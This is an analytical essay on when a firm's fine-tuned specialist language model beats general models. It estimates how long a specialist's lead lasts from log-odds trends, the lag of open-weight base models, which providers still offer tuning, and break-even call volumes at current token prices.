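Suppose the specialist scores 80% and the general model 70%. Their log-odds are 1.386 and 0.847, a difference of 0.539. With a slope of 1 and the trend of 0.55 units a year, the lead lasts 0.539 / 0.55 = 0.98 years, or about 12 months. Doubling either the slope or the pace halves the lead to about six months. At the ends of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the pace, 0.45 and 0.67 units a year, the lead lasts about 14 and 10 months respectively.

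The same ten-point lead lasts longer near the top of the scale, where each extra point takes more capability.

| Specialist | Best general model | Lead (α = 1, r = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 9 months |
| 80% | 70% | 12 months |
| 95% | 85% | 26 months |

A firm can estimate the lead without knowing α and r separately by running last year's best general model and this year's on its own test and measuring how far the log-odds rose. If the scores were 58% and 70%, the log-odds rose by 0.525. A specialist at 80% is 0.539 above this year's general model, so its lead is 0.539 / 0.525 = 1.03 years. This estimate is better because it uses the pace of improvement in the firm's own field.

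The result is a rough estimate even with good data. If each score comes from a separate set of 200 questions, sampling error alone gives the 12-month lead a 95% interval of about 2 to 22 months. For a useful answer, a firm needs a larger test or a line fitted to the scores of several general models.

The main assumption is that general models improve as fast in the firm's field as they do overall. If they improve half as fast, the lead doubles to two years. If a large developer buys training tasks in the field, the lead could end within one release. The formula also assumes that the specialist never changes and that users don't find a better way to use the general model.

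Med-PaLM 2 shows how much the last assumption matters. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, against 81.4% for GPT-4. With a slope of 1 and the slower pace before April 2024, 0.35 units a year, that gap converts to a 13-month lead. Better prompts put GPT-4 ahead before the end of 2023.

### Leads that last longer

Some leads do not shrink as general capability rises, because some answers depend on information that general models cannot access. Suppose their scores can therefore only approach a ceiling c, below 100%. Dividing both scores by c before applying the formula gives the new lead. The results below are for a specialist at 80% and a general model at 70%.

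| Highest score general models can approach | Time until they match the specialist |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months |
| 90% | 18 months |
| 85% | 27 months |
| 80% or lower | Never |

The ceiling matters more than the pace of progress, so the useful questions are what keeps the ceiling low and whether the firm could raise it cheaply.

The simplest case is a lead that comes from private facts. A general model can't learn the contents of a company's files from public data, but it can do better if the company puts those files in the prompt or lets the model search them. The specialist's lead therefore lasts only where the company can't or won't give the general model access, or where retrieval works badly.

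House formats used to be a strong reason to fine-tune, but this advantage is fading. Google Cloud's guide to tuning Gemini, the company's general model, lists fixed output formats and one-word classifications among the main uses. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, so prompting is now cheaper and faster. OpenAI has an interest in moving customers to its newest models, but anyone with a format checker can test the claim about formats.

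A specialist's lead should last longer when it rests on judgment that nobody has written down. Google Cloud also recommends tuning for tasks that are hard to put into words, where the model has to copy behaviour from examples. But better prompts can still shrink that lead. Šuppa and Kopčan closed most of the gap to trained models by having software rewrite the prompts using 500 labelled examples. The scarce resource is then the firm's examples, which it can use to improve a prompt or to fine-tune a model.

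Low running cost is a different kind of advantage, because greater capability does not remove it. Only lower prices do.

### The starting handicap

The formula starts from the specialist's score, which already reflects the limits of its base model. Developers build most specialists on open-weight models, which are weaker than the best closed ones, so part of the gain from domain training only makes up the difference.

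*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to when the open model's weights became public. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon Ergo 175.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. If a firm spends two months tuning a new open model, the specialist's base model will therefore be two months further behind at launch than when its weights were released.

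Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and by 8 points on the ECI. The 8-point gap suggests a lag longer than four months. At the trend of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, and GPT-5.5, which scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, came out more than eight months after it.

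Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that contamination or training aimed at well-known tests inflates open models' public scores more than those of closed models. A firm's own tasks are private, so the longer lag is probably the better one to plan for.

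The models that most firms can afford to tune are further behind still. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary company's computers can hold. Google's Gemma 4 31B is a more realistic base. When it was released in April 2026, its ECI score in Epoch AI's data was 142.4, a level OpenAI's o1 had reached more than 15 months earlier, in December 2024.

### Which models can customers still tune?

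A firm could avoid the handicap by fine-tuning the strongest closed model, but the three leading developers don't appear to offer this as a standard service.

OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs on January 6, 2027, and will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with any versions customers have tuned, on January 14. A customer who tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day could use the result for about a week, unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

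Google still sells tuning, but for models weaker than its best. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026, two days after Google released the stronger Gemini 4 Neon. The November entries for the Gemini 4 models list many features, but not tuning.

The wait for a newer tunable model can be a problem. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer described running a production service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had scheduled that model to shut down in June 2026, and customers could not yet tune any newer Gemini.

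As of June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. It scores 117.5 on the ECI, 45 points below Claude Fable 5.

Open-weight models have become easier to tune. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced a service that manages the computing infrastructure and lets customers train with reinforcement learning. But here too, customers give up some capability for convenience. One of the strongest models added in March 2026, gpt-oss-120b, dates from August 2025. It scores 140.7 on the ECI, while the best closed model at the time of the announcement scored 158.6.

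General models may therefore overtake a specialist that a firm rents on someone else's service, or the provider may switch it off first.

### Retraining on each new base

The lead formula applies to a specialist trained once. If its owner repeats the training on each new open model, the specialist improves as open models do, and its lead can last indefinitely if the domain training adds more than the handicap takes away.

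For the specialist to lead, its domain training has to add more than r × m capability units on the firm's task. Here m is the number of years between the closed models that match the specialist's base and the best general model on the day of comparison. It includes the open-model lag, the time to tune and test, and the time the specialist has been in service.

The table assumes that the best general model scores 70%, the slope is 1 and the pace is 0.55 units a year. It also assumes two months for tuning and testing, and a lag of four months for a large open model or 15 months for a small one.

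| Base model and date | Months behind | Base model's score | Gain needed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large open model, at launch | 6 | 64% | 6 points |
| Large open model, after a year in service | 18 | 51% | 19 points |
| Small open model, at launch | 17 | 52% | 18 points |
| Small open model, after a year in service | 29 | 38% | 32 points |

A gain of 6 points is well within the range that studies have found for training on a narrow task. A gain of 19 is possible, and 32 is rare outside tasks with unusual labels or formats. A firm that tunes a large open model and retrains it every few months has a reasonable chance of staying ahead, while a firm that tunes a small one and does not retrain it for a year usually does not, at least on accuracy.

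Two trends could make the condition harder to meet. The benefit of pretraining on a field's text may keep shrinking, as Meher expects, while the pretraining stays expensive. And if general models start improving faster, r rises and each month of delay takes away more of the specialist's lead.

Retraining on a new base model is cheap compared with starting again, because the labelled examples, grading rules and private tests all carry over. This is the practical basis for Kardos-Nyheim's view that the data and tests outlast the weights. At Thomson Reuters, the final training run cost about 1% of the development budget. A firm that switches base models still has to rerun its tests, look for new kinds of forgetting and sometimes change its training settings, and this work is easy to underestimate.

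Sawers reports that Laurie Voss, who works at the AI monitoring company Arize, thinks companies have split into two groups. A small group, including Cursor and Cognition, trains more than ever, with dedicated teams and computers running reinforcement learning continuously on data from their own products. Everyone else has stopped training and works on prompts, tools and tests. Those tests would also be the starting point for a specialist, so the second group is keeping open the option of training one later with little extra work.

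### The break-even volume

A specialist that is merely as good as a general model can still pay if it is cheaper to run. Let F be the fixed cost of making it, c_g the cost of one call to the general model and c_s the cost of one call to the specialist. After N calls, the general model has cost N × c_g and the specialist F + N × c_s. The two are equal when

N = F / (c_g − c_s)

If a specialist has a fixed cost of $50,000 and costs 0.2 cents a call, compared with 2 cents for a general model, it breaks even after about 2.8 million calls (50,000 / 0.018). If the general model's price halves to 1 cent, the saving per call falls from 1.8 cents to 0.8, and the break-even volume more than doubles to 6.25 million calls.

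If the general model's price keeps falling, some specialists never pay for themselves. Suppose that price halves every year while the specialist's running cost stays at 0.2 cents per call. The two meet after 3.3 years, and until then a firm making a million calls a year saves about $19,000 in total. Recovering $50,000 therefore takes at least 2.6 million calls a year, and a firm with fewer would lose money however long it waited. The fixed running cost is a slightly pessimistic assumption, because the specialist's hardware should get cheaper too.

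The fixed cost, F, is mostly labor. Google Cloud charges for tuning by the token, counting every pass through the training set. Three passes through 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens, which would cost $750 even at a hypothetical $25 per million. Labeling those examples would cost $20,000 if each label took $2 worth of an expert's time. F should also include the firm's expected spending on retraining, and on moving to another supplier if the service closes.

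Accuracy often matters more than the price of a call. If each error costs k to put right, and the two models' error rates are e_g and e_s, the formula becomes

N = F / [(c_g − c_s) + k(e_g − e_s)]

At the earlier scores of 70% and 80%, if correcting a mistake costs 50 cents of someone's time, the specialist saves 5 cents a call by making fewer errors. It also saves 1.8 cents a call in running costs, so it breaks even after about 735,000 calls. The saving from fewer errors lasts only as long as the specialist's lead, so most of those calls have to come early in the first year.

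The same term works against a cheap specialist that is less accurate. If its error rate is ten percentage points higher than the general model's, the extra errors cost 5 cents a call while the specialist saves only 1.8 cents, so it loses money at any volume. A small tuned model suits high-volume work where mistakes cost little, or work where people check every answer anyway.

### What general models cost

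At current prices, many firms fall well short of the break-even volume. The table assumes a call with 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, such as classifying a document of about three pages. The prices for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini come from ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, which copied them in August 2026. The other prices are from October and come from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The last column assumes a specialist that costs $50,000 plus 0.2 cents a call.

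| General model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per call | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | 1.6 cents | 3.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 1.2 cents | 5 million |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | 0.8 cents | 8.3 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol or Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | 0.6 cents | 12.5 million |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | 0.24 cents | 125 million |

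Developers of specialists tend to leave out the last row. If a small general model does the job well enough, the specialist saves almost nothing. The fair comparison is with the cheapest general model that meets the firm's standard, which is the best model only when no smaller one is good enough.

Prices per token can also mislead. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, but 송 (2026), on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that it was 2.8 times cheaper per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, at $2.11. It was also slower and wrote longer answers. Reasoning is the largest hidden cost. If GPT-6.1 Sol writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its 200-token answer, the call costs 1.6 cents instead of 0.6. Google Cloud advises customers to turn reasoning off or to its lowest setting in tuned models, because these models have learned to answer directly. A specialist can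 save a good deal this way if the task doesn't need reasoning.

Prices are falling quickly but unevenly. In August, OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. In October it charged $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which cuts the cost of the call in the table by more than 60%. Quality probably didn't fall, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model in the same line, already scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ECI. Looking at a longer period, Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. At anything near the median rate, a specialist's price advantage over general models of equal quality would disappear within months.

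Prices sometimes rise, however. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in January 2027. Google had just opened that model to tuning, so customers who tune it may see their specialist's running cost double too. Owners of open weights avoid that risk but have to pay for hardware that may sit idle.

Open models may change the calculation more than specialists do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter article, forecasts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work, and that their success will attract investment in efficient models for single fields. It also observes that costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. On this view, cheap specialists fit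 best on work that general models mastered a year or two ago. Their main competitor there is an untuned open model.

### Measuring the gain in computing power

The lead formula uses benchmark trends to convert a specialist's advantage into time. Another method uses computing power. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement made after pretraining as the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same rise in performance. If a technique raises a score from 60% to 70%, and training with five times the computing power would do the same, the gain is 5.

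"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from five kinds of techniques: using tools, prompting, surrounding software, selecting among several answers, and generating better training data. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

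Converting a compute-equivalent gain into a lead time requires an assumed growth rate. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models, counting better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows tenfold a year. A fivefold gain then gives a lead of log 5 / log 10 = 0.70 years, or about eight months, and a twentyfold gain gives about 16 months. These leads are close to those from the benchmark formula, although the two methods share little data.

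Davidson and colleagues took their estimates from published results instead of running new experiments, and each gain applies only to the tasks the original researchers tested. Anyone using a general model can also use several of the techniques, including prompting and tools, so only the gain from training on the firm's own examples gives a specialist a lead.

### The case for waiting

If better models are on the way, a firm might do best to wait for them. Computational scientists studied a similar problem in the 1990s, when computer speed doubled about every 18 months. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) showed that someone planning a long calculation can sometimes finish sooner by waiting to buy a faster machine.

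Suppose a calculation would take W months on today's computer. If the scientist waits t months first, the total time is

t + W × 2^(−t/18)

Waiting helps only if it shortens the run by more than the length of the wait, which is possible when W, the run time on today's machine, is greater than 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. A 36-month calculation finishes soonest if it starts after about 8.5 months. It then takes 26 months on the faster machine, for a total of 34.5 months. A 20-month calculation finishes soonest if it starts immediately.

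A firm that spends two years building a specialist on today's open model will probably finish behind a firm that starts later on a better model, so long projects tied to one base model are a poor choice. A firm risks much less on a project of a few months. The scientist in the example gets nothing until the calculation ends, but a specialist saves money from the day it launches, so each month of waiting gives up a month of savings.

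The argument for waiting also applies only to training. Better base models make an early training run obsolete, but not expert labels, grading rules or records of past decisions, some of which take years to collect. A firm can gather these now, use them to test each new general model, and delay training until one falls short by enough that a specialist would repay F.
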